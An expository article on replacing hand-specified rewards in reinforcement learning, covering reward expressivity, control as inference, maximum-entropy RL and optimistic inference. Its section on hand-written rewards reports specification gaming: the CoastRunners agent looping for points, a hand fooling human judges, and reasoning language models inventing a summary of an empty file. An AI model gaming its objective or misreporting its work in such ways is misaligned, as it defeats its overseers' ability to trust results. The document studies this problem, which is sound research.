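# Alternatives to hand-specified reward functions in reinforcement learning

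## What a reward function does and what can take its place

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go, control robots and, more recently, reason in words. In most of this work, a person decides beforehand which events earn reward and how much. Several lines of research instead interpret the reward as, or replace it with, a probability of success, a preferred distribution of outcomes, a prior over behaviour, or evidence about what the designer meant.

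### The standard formulation

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once per step of delay. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that this is equivalent to the trajectory ending at each step with probability 1 − γ.

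A standard textbook example is a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. The states are the cells, the actions are the four directions, and the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. If the floor is slippery and some moves go sideways, the same policy can reach the goal on one run and enter the fire on another. The agent therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories its policy might produce.

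This treats reward as a utility in the economist's sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the outcomes can be assigned numbers whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7, for example, has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses.

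### The reward hypothesis and its limits

In 2004, Richard Sutton stated the standard view in its strongest form. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If he is right, a suitable reward exists for any goal a designer might have.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this by separating the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. She may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return from the start state. The reward must also be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the agent's latest step. The paper proves that, for each of the three kinds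 of description, there are environments and tasks for which no such reward exists.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, with either assignment acceptable. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because each action belongs to one of those policies. Every combination of actions is therefore optimal, including the two that repeat an action, which the designer wanted to exclude. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state records only the agent's position.

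Some of the counterexamples matter less than this one. In one, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so a designer would probably not mind. Still, inexpressible tasks are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they nearly always found some sets that no reward could express. They found more of them as the acceptable policies became less alike.

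Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They start from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories, and they prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if five axioms hold. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is indifference.
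- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does after mixing each, in the same proportion, with some third option C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already yield a reward of a sort, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. Computing it may require a memory of everything that has happened, however. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that need. It says that placing the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), whichever histories they are. Utility then builds up one step at a time:

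u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The two-state task above breaks this axiom, because the worth of an action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. Enlarging the state, so that it carries the missing information, repairs the problem.

Constraints are a more practical problem, and they break independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its expected damage at or below 1. A slow route makes 5 deliveries and does no damage. A fast route makes 10 but does damage of 2, which is over the limit, so the designer prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot goes out. The slow route averages 2.5 deliveries with no damage, and the fast one averages 5 deliveries with damage of 1, which is within the limit. The designer now prefers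 the fast route, although both routes were mixed with the same alternative of staying in. Bowling and colleagues give a case of the same form, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends the argument to biological drives, on the view that a drive sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

Completeness is also open to doubt. A designer may think that justice and mercy cannot be weighed against each other, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without such incomparable values.

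All of these results concern whether a suitable reward exists, not how to find one. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either returns a reward expressing the task or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment and a full statement of the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who had such a list could give the agent one of those policies directly. The same paper proves that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a reward that works in one environment may not work in another.

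### Why hand-written rewards fail

Designers usually have neither the list nor the model, so they guess. A reward that matches the task exactly is often easy to state (1 for success, 0 for anything else) but very hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may never succeed. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts use ad hoc trial and error to replace it with a denser reward, which gives credit for progress along the way.

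Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known failure of this kind in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It occurred in CoastRunners, a video game in which the player steers a boat around a course. Most people understand the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they used it as the reward when they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

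Instead of finishing the race, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was still on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

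The learning algorithm had worked correctly and found a policy with a high return. The mistake was that the reward didn't suit this course. Giving points for targets is a reasonable way to lead a boat along a route if each target counts only once, but when targets reappear, the boat can keep scoring by staying near them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) also notes that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. A designer therefore can't see the flaw by reading the reward function alone and has to study the course too.

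Three terms describe what happened. The intended reward would express what the designer wants, here something like finishing fast and ahead of the others, but usually nobody writes it down. The proxy reward is what the agent trains on, such as a formula, a game's score or a classifier's output. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it turned the red block upside down instead because its reward was the height of that block's bottom face.

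Krakovna and her co-authors also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a better algorithm can find loopholes that a worse one would miss. Recent evidence from language models suggests the same. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave frontier models eight tasks that they could score well on by improper means, such as inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty. Every model gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often than its predecessor. The more capable versions could also complete some tasks that the earlier ones could not, so part of the rise may reflect more opportunities to game the tasks rather than a stronger tendency to do so.

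In general, a designer can hardly ever choose a proxy that is immune to this kind of divergence. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if every stochastic policy is available, no two reward functions are safe from it unless one of them is constant.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and KL divergence

Most alternatives to a hand-written utility come from probability theory, and a small example introduces the vocabulary. A robot stands at a fork and can go left or right. Before anything is known about the goal, each direction has a prior probability of 0.5. The likelihood of success is 0.9 if the robot goes left and 0.3 if it goes right. These two likelihoods need not add up to 1.

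Suppose that the robot succeeded. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it went each way. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.45 for left and 0.15 for right, and dividing both by their total, 0.6, gives a posterior of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. In control as inference, the designer assumes success, calculates how probable each action is under that assumption, and has the agent choose actions with those probabilities. This agent goes right on a quarter of its runs, whereas one that maximised its chance of success would always go left.

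The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 with natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: swapping them here gives about 0.14. The difference can be much larger when a probability is zero. If q assigns zero probability to going right and p does not, KL(p‖q) is infinite. If instead p assigns zero probability to going right and q is the posterior above, KL(p‖q) is only about 0.29. A penalty on KL divergence can therefore act as a mild preference or an absolute ban, depending on which distribution contains the zeros.

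### What a designer may write down instead

After the boat race, Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could imitate human demonstrations, learn from people's judgements of its attempts, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. They added that an inferred reward could also be wrong. For example, an agent that had learned from racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it is serious. Human judgement can also be mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on people's verdicts, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

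The table lists five things a designer can supply in place of a utility, with the choices that remain.

| What the designer writes down | How the agent uses it | What someone still chooses by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A success likelihood | It computes which actions are probable given success | The probability of success for each state and action, often derived from an ordinary reward |
| A preferred distribution of outcomes | It acts so that the outcomes it brings about resemble that distribution | Which outcomes count, how probable each should be, and how to measure the mismatch |
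| Examples of success | It learns to recognise success and seeks states that look like the examples | The examples, and what to contrast them with |
| A draft reward, treated as evidence | It infers which intended rewards could have led a designer to write that draft | The draft, the candidate rewards, and a model of how designers make mistakes |
| A reference policy | It starts from a trusted policy and pays a penalty for departing from it | The policy or the data behind it, the size of the penalty, and usually a reward as well |

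The rows overlap more than their names suggest. In Levine's version of the first, the likelihood comes from an optimality variable, a made-up yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward. The posterior is then proportional to the prior times exp(r), or exp(r + log prior). The log of a prior over actions therefore acts exactly like an extra term in the reward, and Levine notes that a designer can move any such prior into the reward without changing the answer. With a reference policy, the designer can obtain that term from existing behaviour instead of writing it out.

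The same formula shows that a change of notation achieves little by itself. When actions have deterministic results and the prior is uniform, the probability of a trajectory given success is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon is therefore more probable, given "success", than finishing the race.

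## Turning a reward into a probability of success

For the robot at the fork, the probabilities of success were given. Levine's version of control as inference calculates them from an ordinary reward function and extends the method from a single choice to a whole trajectory. The derivation below assumes deterministic dynamics, so each action has only one possible result.

### From a reward to a distribution over trajectories

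Each time step t has its own optimality variable Oₜ, which equals 1 if the step was optimal and 0 if it was not:

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −4 gives it a probability of 0.02.

Now suppose that Oₜ = 1 at every step. Given the states and actions, the optimality variables are independent, so the probability that all of them equal 1 is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the probability of a trajectory τ given success throughout is therefore

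p(τ | success) ∝ p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))

The exponential is useful because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. With deterministic dynamics, the middle factor is 1 for any trajectory that can happen and 0 for any that can't. For possible trajectories from a given starting state, only the exponential of the return remains.

Suppose an agent can drive a van to a depot by one of three routes, whose returns are −1, −2 and −4. The exponentials of these returns add up to 0.522, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the route's probability at temperature 1. The last column shows the probabilities at temperature 0.5, where each return is divided by 0.5 before taking the exponential.

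| Route | Return | exp(return) | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | −1 | 0.368 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Valley road | −2 | 0.135 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Hill road | −4 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At temperature 1, the van therefore takes the best route on only about 7 trips in 10.

### Working backwards from success

Nobody can list every trajectory in a problem of realistic size, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Inference algorithms avoid the list by working backwards from the last step and storing one number for each state and action. These numbers are the backward messages:

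- β(s, a) is the probability that every step from now on succeeds, if the agent is in state s and takes action a.
- β(s) is the same probability before the agent has chosen an action.

At the last step, β(s, a) is exp(r(s, a)). At any earlier step, it is exp(r(s, a)) times β(s′), where s′ is the state the action leads to. To get β(s), the algorithm averages β(s, a) over the actions, weighted by their prior probabilities. Levine assumes a uniform prior, so the average is a sum times a constant, which he drops because it cancels. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action as β(s, a) / β(s).

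The logarithms of the messages are more familiar quantities. Write Q(s, a) for log β(s, a) and V(s) for log β(s). The three steps become

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions in that state. Here the log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. The result is close to the largest Q when one action is far better than the rest, and noticeably higher when several are nearly as good. Researchers therefore call these Q and V soft value functions.

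The three routes show the recursion at work if they share a road map. At the first junction, the van can take the direct road to the depot, for a reward of −1, or turn off, also for −1, and reach a second junction. From there the valley road costs another 1 and the hill road another 3. The calculation starts at the second junction:

- V there is log(exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = −0.87. The van takes the valley road with probability exp(−1 + 0.87) = 0.88 and the hill road with probability 0.12.
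- At the first junction, Q is −1 for the direct road and −1 − 0.87 = −1.87 for turning off. V is −0.65, so the van goes direct with probability 0.71 and turns off with probability 0.29.

Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the table's figures again, up to rounding.

A program can also learn these values from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the largest Q in the next state. Soft Q-learning replaces that largest value with the soft maximum. When actions have uncertain results, exact conditioning on success makes the agent overestimate the chance of favourable outcomes, so the derivation so far has assumed deterministic dynamics.

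### Why the policy stays random

The policy exp(Q − V) does not maximise the expected return. To find out what it does maximise, let q(τ) be the distribution over trajectories that some policy π produces, and p(τ) the distribution given success. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, q(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities, and p(τ) is exp(return)/Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence between them is

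KL(q‖p) = E[Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + log Z

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. Since log Z does not depend on the policy, making the divergence as small as possible means making this as large as possible:

E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The first term is the expected return. The second is the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. Entropy is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and largest for one that gives every action the same probability. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning means maximizing the two terms together.

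For the van at temperature 1, the expected return is −1.36 and the entropy is 0.71, which add up to −0.65. Always taking the direct road has an expected return of −1 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −1. Choosing among the three routes with equal probability has an expected return of −2.33 and an entropy of 1.10, for a total of −1.23.

The maximum-entropy objective also rewards the agent for entropy it expects later, which gives it a reason to seek out states where it can be more random. Levine notes that entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards randomness in whatever states the agent visits, gives it no such reason. Suppose that the hill road closes and two more roads open beside the valley road, each with a return of −2. The three exponentials for turning off now add up to 0.41, against 0.37 for the direct road, so the van turns off on 52 per cent of its trips, although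 every road there is worse than the direct one. The same would happen if the three roads were lanes of one road and the designer had listed each lane as a separate action.

Randomness is useful when the reward doesn't fully specify what the agent should do. Levine describes an experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues in which a four-legged robot earned reward for speed in any direction. An ordinary agent would settle on one arbitrary direction, while the best maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability. That makes it a better starting point for later training on a particular direction. Robots trained this way also coped well with unexpected disturbances, though in 2018 there was no detailed theory of why.

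The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters when the policy q cannot match the target p exactly. In Levine's example, an action is a number, the reward is high at −1 and +1 and low at 0, and the policy can have only one peak. Minimising KL(q‖p) puts the peak at one of the two good actions, while minimising KL(p‖q) centres it on 0, the worst of the three. Methods that fit a policy to samples weighted by their reward minimise KL(p‖q).

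### The temperature, the shift and the prior

Dividing the reward by a temperature α makes the probability of success exp(r/α). The agent then maximises expected return plus α times entropy. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the van's average return from −1.36 to −1.13. As the temperature approaches 0, the policy approaches the one that maximises expected return alone.

Dividing the rewards by a temperature of 0.5 is the same as doubling them, so a designer who chooses the size of the rewards also sets the temperature. At temperature 1, each extra unit of return makes a route e (about 2.7) times as probable. If the van's return is its travel time in hours with a minus sign, a route that is an hour faster is about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. If the time is measured in minutes, the same gap is 60 units, and the van practically never takes the slower route. An ordinary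 agent would behave the same way in both cases.

The rewards must also be no greater than 0, since exp(r) would otherwise exceed 1 and could not be a probability. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from each of them meets this requirement. Levine treats the result as exactly equivalent, which is correct in his set-up because every trajectory has the same number of steps, so every return falls by the same amount. It is not equivalent on the road map, where the direct road takes one step and the others take two. Subtracting 1 per step changes the returns to −2, −4 and −6 and raises the direct road's probability from 0.71 to 0.87.

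A designer can avoid the shift by not requiring exp(r) to be a probability. Levine shows that exp(r) can serve simply as a weight on each state and action, and that the optimality variable can then be removed without changing the policy. *Variational Inference for Model-Free and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Leibfried, 2022) keeps a success variable but divides the exponential of the return by its total over all trajectories, so rewards can be positive.

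The last choice is the prior over actions. Suppose the van would choose its road at each junction by coin toss if rewards played no part. It would take the direct road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Multiplying these priors by the exponentials and rescaling gives 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02 instead of the table's 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A uniform prior over actions is therefore not always a uniform prior over routes. The two agree when every state offers the same number of actions and every trajectory has the same length.

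Since the log of a prior acts as a reward, the coin tosses add a penalty of 0.69 (minus the log of one half) at each junction. A designer could get the same behaviour by leaving out the prior and setting the returns to −1.69, −3.39 and −5.39. Leibfried keeps the reward and the prior separate, so the agent maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of its policy from the prior. The weight β plays the same role as the temperature. With a uniform prior over a fixed set of actions, this objective and the entropy version differ only by a constant.

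### Where the construction came from

Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system could also control one at the lowest cost, if the costs were quadratic. In that case, but not in general, the average action of the maximum-entropy policy is the best deterministic action.

Several later methods treated the reward itself as a probability, without the exponential. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They related it to expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a statistical model with hidden variables by alternating between estimating those variables and refitting the model. They used this link to identify conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to increase the average return, even when a single update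 changes the policy a lot.

Hagai Attias proposed in 2003 that a planner could assume both the starting state and the goal state and infer the actions in between. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that he had to fix the number of steps in advance and that his plan did not maximise the expected return. Their model removes both limits. It has a yes-or-no reward at the end of a trajectory of unknown length, and the probability of "yes" is the original reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A prior over the length, which is multiplied by the discount factor γ with each further step, replaces discounting. The overall probability of "yes" is then exactly 1 − γ times the expected discounted return, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

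In their approach, each round of inference moves the policy closer to a greedy one. For the robot at the fork, one update gives a posterior of 0.75 for going left. Using that posterior as the next prior gives 0.9, then 0.96, and so on towards 1. Toussaint and Storkey used a faster update that moves straight to the best action, and tested it on a maze of 100 by 100 cells in which a fifth of the agent's moves went astray. Their method matched the policies of two standard planning algorithms in the states the agent was likely to visit, and needed less computation because it could ignore the rest of the maze.

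The exponential form came from control theory, which usually works with costs (negative rewards). In 2005, Bert Kappen showed that one class of control problems can be solved by a path integral, a sum over all possible trajectories that is also used in quantum mechanics. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) gave a more general version. Its total cost is a cost for each state plus the KL divergence between the controlled dynamics and the free dynamics, meaning how the system would move without control. The best controlled distribution over trajectories is then the free distribution times exp(−state costs), rescaled to add up to 1. The lowest achievable total cost is minus the log of the average of exp(−state costs) over uncontrolled trajectories, so a program can estimate it by running the system without control many times.

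This allowed Kappen and colleagues to use approximate inference when exact inference was too large to compute. In one test, a program had to move a tower of blocks by shifting one block at a time to a neighbouring place on a ring. Exact inference worked for four blocks and four places, and it gave equal probability to moving the first block left or right, as the symmetry of the task requires. With six places and 11 time steps, exact inference would have needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a common approximation, often failed to converge on the larger versions of the task, but a slower approximation found a correct plan every time.

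In 2006, Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, used the same KL cost and found a way to simplify the calculation. Let v(s) be the lowest total cost from state s, q(s) the cost of being there, and z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which later work calls the desirability of the state. Then

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

where p is the free dynamics. The equation contains no maximum or minimum and is linear in z, so standard methods of linear algebra solve it. The best controller moves to each next state with probability proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′), and so never makes a move that the free dynamics rule out. Desirability is the backward message β(s) under another name. For the van that tosses coins, it is 0.22 at the first junction, the average of the three exponentials weighted by their priors.

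Todorov's test on shortest paths shows how much the scale of the costs matters. The free dynamics were a random walk on a grid, and each step taken before reaching the destination cost a fixed amount. Dividing v by that amount should give the length of the shortest path. With a cost of 50 per step, the answers were exact after rounding down. With a cost of 1, they were almost perfectly proportional to the true lengths but too large, because the penalty for departing from the random walk was no longer small compared with the cost of a step.

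The linear equation depends on a restriction that a designer may not want. Todorov's controller can choose any transition probabilities that the free dynamics allow, but a real robot has only certain actions, and perhaps no policy over them produces the required probabilities. In path integral control, the penalty on effort must be low in the directions where the noise is strong, as *Constrained stochastic optimal control with learned importance sampling* explains. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) notes that, however the method is derived, it finds the best controller only when the problem's equations can be made linear.

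In 2010, Brian Ziebart put the exponentiated reward directly into the model, with no optimality variable, and used the model to learn a reward from examples of behaviour. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) then connected the exponential form to ordinary control without the restriction on actions. They minimise the KL divergence from the distribution given success, use the resulting policy as the next prior, and repeat. They proved that the expected cost falls towards the ordinary minimum if the first policy gives every action some probability.

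If the van's three routes start with equal probabilities, the first round gives the table's temperature-1 column and the second gives its temperature-0.5 column. After a third round, the direct road has a probability of 0.95. Each round multiplies the probabilities by the same exponentials, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A designer can therefore use inference to find an ordinary policy and need not accept a random one.

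### What the probabilities mean

Levine hoped that reading a reward as the log probability of an event would make rewards easier to interpret and specify. Under this reading, the difference in return between two routes sets how much more often the agent takes one than the other. If a designer wants the van to take the direct road ten times as often as the valley road, the direct road's return must be higher by log 10, or about 2.3, at temperature 1. Some designers may find such ratios easier to judge than points. However, the ratios specify how often the agent should choose a worse route, and a designer who wants the best route every time has no reason to prefer one ratio to another.

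The level of the return has no such meaning. Subtracting 5 from all three routes makes each "probability of success" about 148 times smaller but leaves the policy unchanged. Nobody could estimate these probabilities by running the van a thousand times and counting how often Oₜ was 1. In Toussaint and Storkey's maze, the probability does have a meaning, because the task already defines success as reaching the goal, and an observer can count how often that happens. For a general reward, their method also starts from a number that someone wrote by hand.

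The gains from this line of work are mostly computational: linear equations, approximate inference and proofs of convergence. The methods of Todorov and of Kappen and colleagues accept almost any state cost, but the user must supply it. This fits the description in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) of engineers in the control tradition, who typically take the objective as given and work on computing and implementing a policy for it.

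The designer has more to specify than before. Doubling every reward leaves an ordinary agent's best policy unchanged but changes a maximum-entropy agent's policy, which can also change when the designer splits one action into three. Any error in the reward remains, as with the CoastRunners score, and a lower temperature makes the agent follow the flawed reward more closely. If the direct road passes a school and the designer forgot to include that danger in the reward, halving the temperature sends the van past the school more often.

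## Choosing an inference procedure when outcomes are uncertain

In the van example, each road always led to the same place at the same cost. Most real actions have several possible outcomes, and exact conditioning on success then produces a policy that few designers would want.

### Why conditioning on success assumes good luck

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the floor below. It can take a ramp, which is slow but safe and gives a return of −2. It can also take a stairwell, which is faster and gives a return of 0 if the robot doesn't fall, but half the time it falls and the return is −10. The stairwell's expected return is −5, so an ordinary agent takes the ramp.

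Exact inference compares the routes by their probability of success. At temperature 1, this probability is exp(−2), or 0.135, for the ramp and the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), or 0.500, for the stairwell. With a uniform prior, the robot therefore takes the stairs with probability 0.500/0.635, or 0.79, and its average return is −4.36. Raising the damage of a fall from −10 to −1,000 leaves the probability at 0.79 because exp(−10) is already close to zero. Lowering the temperature brought the van closer to its best route, but it makes the robot do worse. At temperature 0.5, the robot takes the stairs 96 per cent of the time.

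The same thing happens at every step of the backward calculation. The message β(s, a) averages β(s′) over the possible next states, and taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over the next state s′. If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the van's equation returns. If there are several, the best one dominates, even when the others are likely and terrible. For the stairwell, Q is log 0.5, or −0.69, when the expected return is −5. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this optimistic inference.

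As an inference, 0.79 is correct. If many robots chose their route by coin toss, and each then succeeded with the probability its return implies, 79 per cent of the successful ones would have taken the stairs. Only about 1 in 22,000 of those would have fallen, compared with half of all the robots that took the stairs. Conditioning on success therefore changes the probabilities of both the robot's actions and a fall, but the robot can control only its actions.

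Levine describes the calculation as one in which the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, but is penalized by the KL divergence of its chosen dynamics from the true ones. Reducing the chance of falling from one half to almost zero incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which accounts for all of the stairwell's −0.69. An agent that could change the dynamics would use that ability to remove rare disasters.

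The exponential causes the trouble, not conditioning itself. Toussaint and Storkey's likelihood rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 without exponentiating it. On that scale, the ramp's success probability is 0.8 and the stairwell's averages 0.5, so the posterior favours the ramp, and repeated updating would drive the probability of choosing the stairwell to zero.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

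The usual correction keeps the exponential and restricts the answer to distributions that the agent can really bring about. It may choose its action probabilities, but the dynamics stay as they are:

q(τ) = p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ)

The target, the distribution given success, contains the same starting probability and dynamics, multiplied by exp(Σ r)/Z. The KL divergence depends only on the ratio of the two distributions, so the shared factors cancel and leave the same expression as in the deterministic case. Minimising the divergence still maximises expected return plus entropy, but the average is now taken over the real probabilities of each outcome.

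The policy follows by working backwards. At the last step, the agent has to maximise the average of r − log π, and the best choice is again π = exp(r − V), where V is the soft maximum of r. With that choice the average equals V. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and then, on average, the V of wherever it leads. The same argument therefore applies with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

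and the formulas for V and π do not change. The average now comes before the exponential. The stairwell's Q is −5, its weight is exp(−5), or 0.007, and the robot takes the stairs with probability 0.05. Its average return rises to −2.14. Lowering the temperature now helps as it should, and at 0.5 the robot uses the stairs about once in 400 trips. A designer who wanted it never to use them would need a constraint, because a finite penalty always leaves some probability.

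Levine identifies this procedure as structured variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the closest member of a more convenient family. "Structured" refers to the limits on that family, and the important limit here is that the dynamics are held fixed. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers an alternative that drops this limit and approximates the transition probabilities separately from the sequence of states. Its best approximation still tilts the dynamics towards high-value states.

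The price is that the result is no longer the posterior. In general,

log p(success) ≥ E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

up to a constant that comes from the uniform prior, and the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence that remains. For the robot, the left side is −0.45 and the best possible right side is −1.95, so the gap is 1.50. That is a large departure: the posterior at the fork differed from its prior by only 0.13. The designer can no longer say that the robot acts as successful robots probably acted. What she gets is the closest imitation of them by a robot that has no control over its luck.

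### Noisy rewards

Rewards can also be random. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He et al., 2026) analyzes an action whose reward R is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(R) is then exp(μ + σ²/2), so exact inference treats noise as extra reward, and the agent seeks it. For example, an action with a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 counts as a reward of 2, so the agent prefers it to a certain reward of 1.

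Their remedy is to make the optimality variable depend only on the mean reward. In practice, a program learns to predict the average reward and puts that prediction into the exponential instead of the reward it received. This is the same correction as in the stairwell example, except that the averaging is done first. A designer can easily miss the problem because the randomness may come from a noisy sensor or an inconsistent human judge rather than a deliberate choice.

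### Uncertainty about the model

So far the robot has known the odds. Now suppose that the stairwell is either always safe or always dangerous, and the robot doesn't know which. One attempt would tell it which for every later trip, so the attempt may be worth making even if the risk isn't justified for that trip alone. Exploration is the problem of balancing such attempts against using what the agent already knows, and the standard scheme handles it badly.

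O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show this with a choice among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. They measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best action from the start. With enough rounds left, the best plan is to try the second action immediately. The regret is then 0 if the action gives 2 and 3 if it gives −2, an average of 1.5.

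Soft Q-learning, the standard scheme, uses the average of the agent's beliefs about each action's reward. The second action's average is 0, so it looks worse than all the others. With ten actions, the agent tries it about once in 25 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 200,000 at a temperature of 0.1. Even at the best temperature, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions. The "posterior" over optimal actions is almost unrelated to the probability that an action is best given the agent's evidence, which is one half for the second action.

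Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses the real probability. Before each round, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. In this problem, it tries the second action half the time until it knows the answer, and its average regret is 2. However, in a large environment the agent may be unable to sample exactly from its beliefs.

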